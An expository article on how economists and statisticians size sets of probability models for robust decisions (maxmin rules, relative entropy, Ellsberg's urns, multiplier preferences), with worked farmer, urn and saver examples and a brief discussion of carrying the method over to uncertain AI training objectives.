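# How economists size a set of models, and whether the method carries over to AI objectives

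## Why the size of a set of models matters

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome depends partly on things the chooser does not control. Its standard rule, expected utility, requires a probability for every outcome, but people often lack probabilities they trust. For example, a central bank may have several forecasting models that disagree, and a government setting climate policy relies on models that nobody can yet check against the outcome. Statisticians and economists have therefore developed rules for a decision maker who has a set of probability distributions and wants an action that does tolerably well under all of them. How cautious that action is depends heavily on the size of the set.

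### One model, several models, all models

A farmer must decide in spring what to do with a field, without knowing whether the season will be wet or dry. Maize thrives in a wet season but fails in a dry one. A mixed planting does less well than maize in a wet season but survives a dry one. The farmer can also rent the field to a neighbour for the same amount either way. The farmer gives each result a number, called a utility, that measures how good it would be.

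| | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 100 | 0 |
| Mixed planting | 80 | 30 |
| Rent out the field | 50 | 50 |

A model is a probability distribution over what may happen. Here there are only two outcomes, so a model is a single number, the chance of a dry season. The farmer's best forecast, say 20%, is the baseline model, which the farmer would use if it were fully trustworthy. An action's expected utility is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Maize gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, the mixed planting gives 70 and renting gives 50, so the farmer plants maize.

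Now suppose the farmer doubts the 20%. Under a rule called maxmin expected utility, the farmer works out each action's expected utility under every model in the set, then chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. Drought hurts both kinds of planting, so the worst model for either one is the model with the highest chance of a dry season.

| Chances of a dry season in the set | Maize, at worst | Mixed, at worst | Rent, at worst | Choice | Utility given up if 20% was right |
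|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% only | 80 | 70 | 50 | Maize | 0 |
| 10% to 30% | 70 | 65 | 50 | Maize | 0 |
| 0% to 50% | 50 | 55 | 50 | Mixed | 10 |
| 0% to 100% | 0 | 30 | 50 | Rent | 30 |

The farmer's choice changes when the set extends past 40%, and again when it extends past 60%. The farmer's forecast and utilities are the same in every row. The last column shows conservatism, the expected performance under the baseline that the farmer gives up for a better worst case. If 20% was right, the farmer who rents has given up 30 points out of 80.

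The statisticians Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, show a similar switch in a made-up public health problem whose model has 28 parameters. A health service must choose between funding a vaccine and leaving things as they are. Under the baseline model, leaving things as they are had a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses were more spread out. Once they allowed a worst-case model even a very small distance from the baseline, the vaccine came out ahead. When they instead perturbed the same model at random, the vaccine was never more likely than the alternative to be the better choice. The switch is therefore little evidence of whether the vaccine was a good idea, because it came from looking for the worst case, and the size of the set determined whether it happened.

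A switch can also be nearly harmless, unlike the farmer's last one. In the same paper, Watson and Holmes compare schedules for breast cancer screening. The best schedule under the baseline is a first screen at 59 and another every 15 months. Tiny departures from the baseline put a different schedule first, but neighbouring schedules have almost the same expected loss, so a health service that picked the wrong one would do little harm.

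### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The economists Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, separate three ways the farmer might be unsure. Risk is knowing the probabilities but not the outcome, as when the farmer knows that the chance of drought is 20% but not whether one will come. Ambiguity is not knowing how much weight to give to rival models, as when one weather office forecasts a 20% chance, another forecasts 50%, and the farmer cannot tell which to believe. Misspecification means that a model gives flawed probabilities in some way the decision maker cannot identify. For example, both offices might treat each season as independent of the last when droughts in fact come in runs, which would make both forecasts wrong.

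*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes risk, ambiguity and misspecification by what the decision maker knows about the true model. Someone who knows the true model faces only risk. Someone who knows only that it is in the set faces ambiguity, and someone who suspects it may not be in the set faces misspecification.

The distinction between ambiguity and misspecification matters for size because ambiguity often comes with a ready-made list of models, while misspecification does not. The farmer has two forecasts, each with somebody's reasons behind it, so the set can be those two. *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) points out that a decision maker who knew precisely what was wrong with a model would presumably just repair it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose keeping the models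 that somebody has reasons for and adding every other probability distribution, each with a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest model on the list. Distributions far from the list then have little influence on the choice. If the penalty is infinite for everything off the list, the rule reduces to maxmin over the list.

All of this needs a way to measure how far apart two models are.

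### Likelihood ratios and relative entropy

In the simplest example, the baseline model is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio of some data is their probability under the alternative divided by their probability under the baseline. For one head it is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and for one tail it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ratios for separate tosses multiply, so seven heads and three tails give 1.2⁷ × 0.8³, or about 1.83. Those ten tosses are about 1.83 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, which is weak evidence of bias. Sixty heads in a hundred tosses give a ratio of about 7.5.

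Relative entropy is the average of the logarithm of this ratio when the alternative is true. Write $q$ for the chance of heads under the alternative and $q_0$ for the chance under the baseline. Then for one toss

$$R(q, q_0) = q \ln \frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{1-q_0}.$$

With $q = 0.6$ and $q_0 = 0.5$, this comes to about 0.020. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.37 from the fair coin, and a two-headed coin is 0.69 from it. The measure is zero only when the two models are identical, but it is not symmetric, so it is a distance only in a loose sense. If the two-headed coin is the baseline and the fair coin is the alternative, the relative entropy is infinite, because a single tail would rule out the baseline. QuantEcon's online lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* calls such an outcome a "smoking gun".

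Relative entropy is useful here because it is tied to how quickly data can separate two models. The notes *Information Theory and Large Deviations in the Foundations of Statistics* set out Sanov's theorem, by which the chance that $n$ draws from one distribution will look like draws from another shrinks roughly like $e^{-nR}$ for large $n$, where $R$ is the relative entropy between them. A model with half the relative entropy to the baseline therefore takes about twice as much data to tell from it.

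The same formula works for the farmer, with drought in place of heads. Relative to the 20% baseline, a 40% chance of drought has a relative entropy of 0.105, a 60% chance has 0.38, and certain drought has 1.61. If the farmer's set contains all models within a fixed radius of the baseline, measured in relative entropy, the farmer plants maize when the radius is below 0.105, chooses the mixed planting when it is between 0.105 and 0.38, and rents out the field when it is above 0.38. At a radius of 1.61, the set contains every possible model.

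### The two extreme sets

A set with one model in it takes the farmer back to ordinary expected utility and complete trust in the forecast.

At the other extreme, the set contains all models. If the farmer prefers one action to another only when it is better under every model, the farmer cannot rank the actions. Maize is best when the chance of drought is below 40%, the mixed planting between 40% and 60%, and renting above that, so no action is better than another under every model. Hansen and Sargent make the general point that a decision maker who refuses to put weights on the models is left with many decision rules that cannot be ranked.

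Under the maxmin rule the farmer can reach a decision, which is to rent out the field, but the rule can be too cautious. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace this kind of behaviour to an axiom they call caution, under which the decision maker chooses a sure result over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every model considered. When the set holds everything, that condition is very hard to meet. Watson and Holmes object to the rule in this limiting case, which the statistician Abraham Wald put forward in 1950, because it treats every situation with "extreme pessimism" and ignores evidence about which outcomes are plausible. A farmer who follows it would rent out the field even with a century of rainfall records showing that droughts are rare. Hansen and Marinacci similarly object that when a set is merely too large, the decision maker may find that little of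 value can be said.

The useful sets are therefore somewhere in between, and choosing their size requires a method that the axioms do not provide. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) notes that existing axiomatic work gives little guidance on how to carry a setting for this kind of caution from one problem to another. Watson and Holmes list several mathematical reasons for using relative entropy but concede that none of them provides "a constructive approach for choosing the KL radius" (KL, short for Kullback-Leibler, is another common name for relative entropy).

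A radius of 0.105 also means very little to most people. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a reply to Watson and Holmes, argue that sets of this kind are too abstract for anyone to size by intuition. More worryingly, they add that with a lot of data, a statistician's estimate becomes very precise, and a set of fixed radius around it contains only distributions that give nearly the same answer. The decision then looks robust, even though the model behind the estimate may be badly wrong.

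One way to interpret the radius is by how often a statistical test on the available data would confuse the alternative model with the baseline. Economists call this the detection-error probability.

### When the objective is uncertain too

Expected utility depends on probabilities and utilities. So far the farmer has doubted only the probabilities, but the utilities could also be wrong. Watson and Holmes acknowledge that their framework ignores this possibility and that a complete analysis would have to include it.

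Developers train an AI system to maximise an objective, a function that scores what the system does. A central problem is that they are often unsure which objective captures what they want. When they train a language model, for example, they commonly use a learned score in place of a human judge, and two such scores fitted to the same human judgements can disagree about a new answer. A natural response is to borrow the economists' approach by collecting a set of plausible objectives and choosing the behaviour with the highest worst-case score across the set.

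There is some reason to hope that this will work. Robert and Rousseau recall that the statistician Herman Rubin observed that probabilities and losses affect a decision only through their product. For the farmer, raising the chance of drought from 20% to 40% has the same effect on the ranking of the three actions as keeping it at 20% and counting everything that happens in a dry year 2.67 times as heavily. Someone who saw only the farmer's choice could not tell whether the farmer distrusts the forecast or trusts it and especially dreads a dry year. In the arithmetic of the choice, then, a set of utilities can have the same effect as a set of probabilities.

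With enough seasons of rainfall records, we can distinguish a 20% chance of drought from a 40% chance, but we can't learn from them how heavily a dry year ought to count. For that, somebody would have to ask the farmer or study the farmer's past choices, and the answers might be inconsistent or hasty.

A farmer who admits every probability still has a safe choice, because the rent is the same whatever the weather. Someone who admits every possible objective has no safe choice, because for any action, including doing nothing, some objective ranks it last. If every objective is scored from 0 to 1, each action has a worst case of 0, and the maxmin rule cannot choose between them. What the builder leaves out therefore matters even more for a set of objectives than for a set of probabilities.

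Whether a rule made for sizing sets of probabilities also works for sets of objectives depends on details that vary considerably between applications. We can identify these details by asking four questions.

- What is in the set? It might hold a short list of named models, everything within some distance of a baseline, or a family of utility functions.
- What fixes its size? Sometimes it is data, and sometimes it is a convention or whatever makes the mathematics tractable.
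- What evidence could shrink it? For the farmer, more seasons would do. For some decisions, the evidence arrives only after it has stopped being useful.
- What does the caution cost? The farmer paid nothing, 10 points or 30, depending only on the width of the set.

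## Ellsberg's urns and the sets that choices reveal

An urn is a good place to start on those four questions because everyone can see exactly what the evidence is. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Ellsberg (1961) used urns to argue that many reasonable people do not choose as if they had a probability for every event. Later economists proved that choices like these can reveal a set of probabilities, but it has been harder to settle what such a set means.

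### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a bettor can win $100 by betting on its colour. The bettor faces two choices:

- a bet on red, or a bet on black;
- a bet on "red or yellow", or a bet on "black or yellow".

People usually choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. Both bets have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3.

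No single probability $b$ of drawing black fits these choices. Choosing red over black implies that $b$ is below 1/3. "Red or yellow" wins with chance $1 - b$ and "black or yellow" with chance 2/3, so choosing the latter implies that $b$ is above 1/3. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage gave for expected utility. Under this principle, something that two bets share should not affect the choice between them, but adding yellow to both bets in the first pair reverses the choice.

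Maxmin expected utility can explain the pattern. If winning has a utility of 100 and losing a utility of 0, the worst-case values of the four bets are as follows.

| Chances of black in the set | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 only | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.32 to 0.35 | 33.3 | 32 | 65 | 66.7 |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 | 66.7 |
| 0 to 2/3 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

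Every row except the first produces Ellsberg's pattern. If the set runs from $l$ to $h$, then in the worst case the bet on black is worth $100l$ and the bet on "red or yellow" is worth $100(1-h)$, so the pattern requires only that $l < 1/3 < h$. A bettor who is nearly sure of an even split makes the same two choices as one who has no idea, so we can infer almost nothing about the size of the set from these choices.

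### Measuring the set

To find the size, an experimenter can ask the bettor to choose between the bet on black and lotteries that pay the same $100 with a known chance. The matching probability is the known chance at which the bettor is indifferent. If it is 25%, then under maxmin the bet on black is worth $100l$ and the lottery is worth 25, so $l$ is 0.25. The bettor's attitude to risk does not matter, because both options have the same two possible outcomes.

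The upper end of the set, $h$, comes from the bet on "red or yellow". If the bettor values that bet the same as one with a known 58.3% chance of winning, then $1 - h$ is 0.583 and $h$ is 0.417. We would expect this from someone who treats black and yellow alike, because if yellow also has a chance of at least 0.25, at most 0.417 of the 2/3 is left for black.

The matching probability also shows how much a bettor gives up by being cautious. If the baseline is an even split, the bet on black actually has a 33.3% chance of winning, but this bettor would exchange it for a known chance of just over 25%, giving up as much as 8.3 percentage points. A bettor whose set runs from 0 to 2/3 would exchange it for any known chance above zero.

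### The Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem

All of this assumes the bettor follows the maxmin rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out what a person's choices must look like for that to be true. They state six axioms about how a person ranks acts, which assign a lottery over prizes to each state of the world (here, each colour of ball).

Four of the axioms are standard. First, the person can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive. Second, the rankings are continuous, so mixing in a small enough chance of something else does not reverse a strict preference. Third, if one act is at least as good as another in every state, it is at least as good overall. Fourth, the person strictly prefers some act to another.

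The other two axioms replace the independence axiom of expected utility. Under independence, if someone prefers act $f$ to act $g$, they also prefer a mixture of $f$ and $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$, whatever $h$ is. Certainty independence requires this only when $h$ is constant, meaning it gives the same lottery in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler argue for the weaker axiom partly because a mixture with a constant act is easier to picture, but hedging is a more important reason.

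The bettor with a 25% match values the bet on black at 25 and, treating the colours alike, values the bet on yellow at 25 too. Suppose a fair coin decides, after the draw, which bet counts. If the ball is black or yellow, the bettor wins half the time, so the overall chance of winning is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, whatever the proportion of black to yellow. The combined bet is therefore worth 33.3, although each bet alone is worth 25. Full independence rules this out, because it requires a mix of two equally good bets to be no better than either one alone. A constant act cannot serve as a hedge, since it pays the same whichever colour comes up.

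Under the last axiom, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts must be at least as good as either one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices satisfy the axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that the person ranks each act $f$ by

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\, u(f(s)),$$

where $s$ runs over the states. The set is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit.

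Their proof builds the set one act at a time. For each act, they find a distribution under which its expected utility equals the value revealed by the person's choices, and no other act's expected utility is below its own revealed value. For our bettor, the bet on black contributes the distribution with a 0.25 chance of black, and the bet on "red or yellow" contributes the one with 0.417. The set consists of all these distributions and everything between them. It is unique because if two different sets fitted the same choices, some distribution would be in only one of them, and one could construct an act whose value differed between the two sets. But the person is indifferent between that act and only one level of sure utility, so the two sets cannot both be right.

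The set is unique only because, by convention, it must be convex, which means that it contains every average of its members. Adding averages never changes the worst case, so choices can't show whether a person considers only a few models or the whole range they span. For example, a farmer who takes two forecasts seriously, 20% and 50%, chooses exactly like one who also takes every forecast between them seriously.

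### What the evidence allows

The evidence about the urn allows any chance of black from 0 to 2/3, but the bettor's set runs only from 0.25 to 0.417. These ranges are consistent because the theorem derives the set from the bettor's choices, not from what the bettor was told about the urn. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, stress that the set represents a preference and need not match any set of probabilities the person was given or has in mind.

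Ellsberg had something closer to evidence in mind. *A more robust definition of multiple priors* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, 2009) quotes a passage in which he describes someone left with the distributions that his information "does not permit him confidently to rule out". Two later theories include the evidence explicitly.

The first makes it part of the problem. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, study a person who receives an objective set $P$ of possible distributions and ranks pairs, each made up of a set and an act. Under their axioms the person applies maxmin to a selection from $P$, which may be all of it or a single distribution. With some further axioms, the selection is $P$ shrunk towards its centre:

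$$(1 - \varepsilon)\, s(P) + \varepsilon P,$$

where $s(P)$ is a kind of average of the set (the midpoint, for an interval) and $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, measures the person's aversion to imprecise information. In the urn $P$ is the interval from 0 to 2/3 and the midpoint is 1/3, so a 25% match means that $\varepsilon$ is 1/4.

This approach lets us predict how the set should change with the evidence. Suppose the experimenter reveals that at least ten balls are black and at least ten are yellow. The evidence now allows chances from 1/9 to 5/9, and with the same $\varepsilon$ the bettor's set narrows to between 0.278 and 0.389. The new matching probability should be about 27.8%, which an experimenter could check. But somebody has to supply $P$, and Gajdos and colleagues say they have no theory of where it comes from.

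Gilboa and colleagues instead give the person two rankings. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. Under their axioms, one option ranks objectively above another only if every distribution in a set agrees. That requirement left the farmer's options unranked, so the person needs the subjective ranking to decide. Consistency requires the subjective ranking to preserve the objective one, and caution requires it to favour a sure result unless there is an objective case for the uncertain one. Under these two further conditions, the subjective ranking is maxmin over the same set.

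If the set contains everything the evidence allows, a cautious bettor would have to choose a known 1% chance of winning over the bet on black, since there might be no black balls. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is extreme on this reading. They note that without caution, the set behind the subjective ranking can be smaller than the objective one.

They also remark that what counts as hard evidence is subjective, like the choice of significance level in a statistical test. Suppose someone draws a ball 90 times, replacing it each time, and 30 of the draws are black. A test at the 5% level would rule out chances of black outside roughly 0.24 to 0.44, while a test at the 1% level would rule out only chances outside roughly 0.22 to 0.47. More draws would narrow both ranges, but someone would still have to choose the level.

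### Separating the set from the attitude towards it

Even a precisely measured set can be misleading, because maxmin is only one way to use a set. A more general rule, α-maxmin, gives weight α to an act's worst expected utility over the set and weight 1 − α to its best. Siniscalchi's *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors* (2005) uses the three-colour urn to show that maxmin over the range from 1/6 to 1/2 produces the same choices as α-maxmin, with α = 3/4, over the full range from 0 to 2/3. The bettor with the 25% match fits at least four descriptions.

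| Chances of black in the set | How the bettor uses the set | Value of the bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.417 | Worst case only | 25 |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | 3/4 worst case, 1/4 best case | 0.75 × 16.7 + 0.25 × 50 = 25 |
| 0 to 2/3 | 5/8 worst case, 3/8 best case | 0.625 × 0 + 0.375 × 66.7 = 25 |
| 0 to 2/3 | 1/4 worst case, 3/4 midpoint | 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 33.3 = 25 |

The four descriptions agree about every bet on this urn, so no further questions about the urn could distinguish them. The first bettor has a fairly narrow set and is very pessimistic about it, while the last two take every composition seriously but are less pessimistic. Gilboa and Schmeidler's set is unique only if we assume the maxmin rule.

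Siniscalchi proposes a definition that does not depend on the rule. A distribution is a plausible prior if, on some group of acts, the person chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with that distribution would, and no other distribution fits. Our bettor has two plausible priors, which put the chance of black at 0.25 and 0.417 under all four descriptions. The definition settles which priors describe the bettor's choices, but not whether the bettor thinks an urn with no black balls is possible.

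Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, set out to separate the two things. In their model the person has weights $\mu$ over the models as well as a set of them, and values an act by

$$V(f) = \sum_{\pi} \mu(\pi)\, \varphi\big(E_\pi[u(f)]\big),$$

where $\pi$ runs over the models and $E_\pi[u(f)]$ is the act's expected utility under each one. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the models collapse into their weighted average. If it bends downwards, the person dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from model to model. The weights are then the person's beliefs, and the bend in $\varphi$ is the attitude.

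Suppose a bettor thinks an urn is equally likely to have no black balls or no yellow ones. If the utility of winning is 1 and $\varphi$ is the square root, the bet on black has a matching probability of 1/6. An experimenter who assumed maxmin would conclude that the lowest probability of black in the set is 1/6, but black does not have that probability under either model. The matching probability rises to 1/3 if $\varphi$ is linear and falls towards zero as $\varphi$ becomes more concave, even though the bettor's beliefs about the urn stay the same.

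The separation is also less clear in behaviour than in the formula. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi define a person's relevant priors as the smallest set such that the person always prefers an option that is better under every prior in the set, and they compute this set for three savers. Two of them, Ann and Bob, have identical beliefs, giving equal weight to a model in which the good state has a 75% chance and one in which it has a 25% chance. They differ only in that Bob's $\varphi$ is more curved, yet Ann's relevant priors run from 30% to 70% and Bob's from about 27% to 73%. When they can invest in an asset that returns 1.2 or 0.9 per unit invested, Ann saves 78% of her wealth and Bob saves 52%.

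A third saver, Chloe, has Bob's $\varphi$ but slightly less extreme models, chosen so that her relevant priors match Ann's. She saves 65%. Only the gap between Ann and Chloe can safely be attributed to attitude, because Bob's revealed set also differs from Ann's. With an exponential $\varphi$ the problem disappears, because the relevant priors are just the two models and everything between them, however strong the aversion. Whether a revealed set partly reflects the person's attitude therefore depends on the shape of $\varphi$, which nobody observes directly.

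Gajdos and colleagues add that the smooth model separates attitude from information only if we assume the person's beliefs match the information available. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) study a special case with a firmer link to evidence, in which the person believes data could reveal the true model. An urn fits this case if one can keep drawing and replacing balls, because the share of black draws eventually settles near the urn's true share.

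### What people do in experiments

Experimenters have mostly confirmed Ellsberg's prediction that a majority of people avoid the ambiguous bet when they stand to win money. The aversion is stronger when the known chance of winning is moderate or high. In some experiments where people stand to lose money, most prefer the ambiguous bet.

Maxmin cannot describe people who seek ambiguity. A bettor who matched black at 40% and yellow at 40% would need a set in which each colour always has at least a 40% chance, but the two chances add up to only 2/3. To describe this bettor, we would need a different rule, such as α-maxmin with more weight on the best case.

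The measurement may also create some of the aversion. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, compared people who evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together with people who evaluated only one of them. The first group showed ambiguity aversion, but in the second it seemed to disappear. This is a problem for matching probabilities, which always put the vague bet beside a known chance. The comparison might partly produce the interval from 0.25 to 0.417, and a bettor who saw only the ambiguous urn might behave as if the set were a single point.

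A more recent experiment raises a different problem. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. The subject picks an urn, and the experimenter draws two balls from it, replacing the first before drawing the second. The subject wins if the colours match. If the share of red is $q$, the chance of winning is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 50% for an even split and higher for any other (58% when $q$ is 0.7). The unknown urn is therefore never worse, yet subjects frequently avoided it when playing for real money.

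Maxmin can't explain that choice with any set of models, because the unknown urn is worth at least 50 under every model. The smooth model fails for the same reason. These subjects seem to dislike ambiguity itself, regardless of how it affects their chances. If the same dislike lowers their matching probabilities in Ellsberg's urn, part of the width of the set we infer comes from that dislike and not from which compositions they take seriously.

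A set measured at one stake may not apply at another, either. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi point out that under certainty independence, someone whose utility is linear in money must have the same attitude to ambiguity regardless of their wealth or the size of the prize. They cite experiments in which the same person's attitude changed with the stakes and the kind of problem.

### Are Ellsberg's choices rational?

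If Ellsberg's choices are a mistake, we should hesitate to base policy on a set inferred from them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts the choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. They also question whether the sets in theories of ambiguity aversion are beliefs in any useful sense.

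The three-colour urn shows how someone could refuse information. Suppose a bettor whose set contains every composition has to choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and can first find out whether the ball is yellow. Without the information, the bettor takes "black or yellow", worth 66.7, over "red or yellow", worth 33.3. If the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow, the choice is between red and black. Updating each model in the set gives chances of red from 1/3 to 1, so red is worth at least 33.3, while black may be worth nothing. The bettor then picks red. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing "red or yellow", which the bettor values at 33.3 beforehand, so the bettor would rather not know.

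With a smaller set, the bettor still refuses the information but would lose less by accepting it. If the chance of black ranges from 0.25 to 0.417, the bettor still switches to red on hearing that the ball is not yellow, because red is then worth 44.4 at worst and black 42.9. Accepting the information now lowers the bet's worst-case value by 8.3 points instead of 33.3.

*Economics and Philosophy* published both the critique and several replies. In one reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts that the behaviour follows but denies that it is irrational. He argues that information still has positive value for the bettor, who refuses it only as a substitute for being able to commit in advance to "black or yellow". More generally, a theorist can have any two of three things: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people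 carry out once made. Expected utility satisfies the last two by restricting attitudes to ambiguity.

This is a fair defence of the theory's consistency, though it leaves the bettor turning down something free. The most popular remedy in applied work, which Siniscalchi traces to Epstein and Schneider, requires a person's set to contain every combination of a chance for the first piece of news with a chance for what follows it. If we enlarge the bettor's set in this way, it includes models in which the chance of red is as low as 1/9 or as high as 1, even though everyone knows that a third of the balls are red. The size of the set would then depend partly on the order in which the news arrives.

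Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that without information, any choice of a single probability is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. Other respondents argued that, rational or not, such preferences help to explain economic behaviour.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, sides partly with the critics. He agrees that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity, and thinks one should look for robust choices. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A believer gets 9 if the chosen god exists, −11 if a different one does and −1 if there is none, while a secular life gives −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. A faith therefore has a higher expected value than the secular life only if its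 god has more than a 5% chance of existing. With more than 20 equally credible faiths, their gods cannot all be that likely, and nothing favours one faith over another, so Nehring concludes that the secular life is the robust choice.

The conclusion depends on the options available. If there were only one faith to choose from, the argument from symmetry would not apply, so a robust chooser may violate the usual requirement that adding options should not reverse an earlier preference. When Nehring keeps that requirement and gives up independence instead, he gets a version of maxmin, which he calls a "semi-rational" response to ambiguity. In that version, the set contains exactly the priors that the person considers reasonable, so its size depends on how much evidence it takes to make a prior unreasonable.

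## Entropy-bounded sets and a saver who distrusts the income forecast

Economists who study saving usually start with a single forecasting model, fitted to past income, and have no list of alternatives. They can still build a set by including every model whose relative entropy to that baseline is small. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) applies this approach to a household deciding how much to spend and save. Its epigraph is a passage in which Descartes imagines a malignant being trying to deceive him, and the household plans as if such a being could tamper with the income forecast.

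### The saver and the opponent

The starting point is the permanent-income model, in which people base their spending on their long-run income rather than this year's earnings. The 1999 model has no final year, but two years are enough to show how the imagined opponent works.

Suppose a saver earns 5 this year, in units of $10,000. The baseline model for next year's income is a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Each year's utility is $-(10-c)^2$, where $c$ is consumption, so utility is highest when consumption is 10. Savings earn no interest, and the saver weights both years equally.

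A saver who trusts the baseline saves nothing and expects to consume 5 in both years. A wider spread of possible incomes would not change this, because with a squared loss it lowers expected utility by the same amount however much the saver puts aside.

A saver who distrusts the baseline imagines an opponent who sees the savings plan and then lowers the mean of next year's income by $m$. The shifted model has a relative entropy of $m^2/2$ to the baseline, and the opponent pays a price θ for each unit. If the saver puts aside $s$, the opponent chooses $m$ to maximise

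$$(5 - s + m)^2 - \theta\,\frac{m^2}{2},$$

which gives $m = 2(5-s)/(\theta-2)$ when θ is above 2. The saver foresees this and, leaving out a constant, minimises

$$(5+s)^2 + \frac{\theta}{\theta-2}\,(5-s)^2.$$

The solution is $s = 5/(\theta-1)$. (If the opponent could change the spread of income as well as its mean, the saver would lose a further constant amount but save the same.)

| Price θ | Mean income next year in the worst-case model | Amount saved | Utility given up if the baseline was right |
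|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | $50,000 | $0 | 0 |
| 11 | $40,000 | $5,000 | 0.5 |
| 6 | $30,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 3 | $0 | $25,000 | 12.5 |

For comparison, the trusting saver's expected utility over the two years is −51. With θ = 6, the saver puts aside $10,000, which would allow consumption of $40,000 in both years if mean income fell to $30,000. This precautionary saving guards against a forecast that is too high on average. In most models, people instead save against risk because an extra dollar is worth disproportionately more to them when they are poor.

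The saver does not expect $30,000. In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002) distinguish the unknown model that generates the data from the baseline the saver forecasts with, and from the worst-case model, which is only a by-product of looking for a plan that holds up well.

In the full model, the opponent can distort income in every period and base each distortion on everything that has happened so far. Lasting falls in income do the most harm, because a saver can smooth out a single bad year but not a permanent loss. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* gives an example in which temporary shocks to income are twice as large as permanent ones, yet permanent shocks cause 99% of the variance in consumption changes. The opponent therefore concentrates on making bad luck last longer than the baseline predicts.

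### The multiplier formula

The same game works for any plan and any baseline. Write $q$ for the baseline and $U$ for the utility that the plan yields, which is $u(s)$ in state $s$. Under multiplier preferences, the value of the plan is

$$V = \min_p \big\{ E_p[U] + \theta R(p, q) \big\},$$

where $p$ runs over all probability distributions and $R(p,q)$ is the relative entropy of $p$ to $q$.

To find the minimum, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $p(s)$ to zero:

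$$u(s) + \theta\left(\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Only $u(s)$ and the ratio $p(s)/q(s)$ vary from state to state, so the ratio must be proportional to $e^{-u(s)/\theta}$. The worst-case model is therefore

$$p^*(s) = \frac{q(s)\,e^{-u(s)/\theta}}{E_q[e^{-U/\theta}]}.$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It raises the probability of states in which the plan does badly and lowers the probability of states in which it does well. Taking logarithms gives

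$$\theta \ln \frac{p^*(s)}{q(s)} = -u(s) - \theta \ln E_q[e^{-U/\theta}].$$

The average of the left-hand side under $p^*$ is the opponent's payment, $\theta R(p^*,q)$. Adding the plan's expected utility under $p^*$ cancels the $-u(s)$ term and leaves

$$V = -\theta \ln E_q[e^{-U/\theta}].$$

Suppose a plan yields a utility of 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, the baseline gives even odds, and θ = 1. The tilting weights are $e^{-1} = 0.368$ for the good state and 1 for the bad one, so the worst-case chance of the bad state is 1/1.368, or 0.731. This worst-case model has a relative entropy of 0.111 from the baseline. Expected utility under the model is 0.269, and adding the entropy penalty of 0.111 gives a value of 0.380.

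| Price θ | Worst-case chance of the bad state | Relative entropy | Expected utility in the worst case | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.005 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.119 | 0.283 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.653 | 0.007 | 0.137 |

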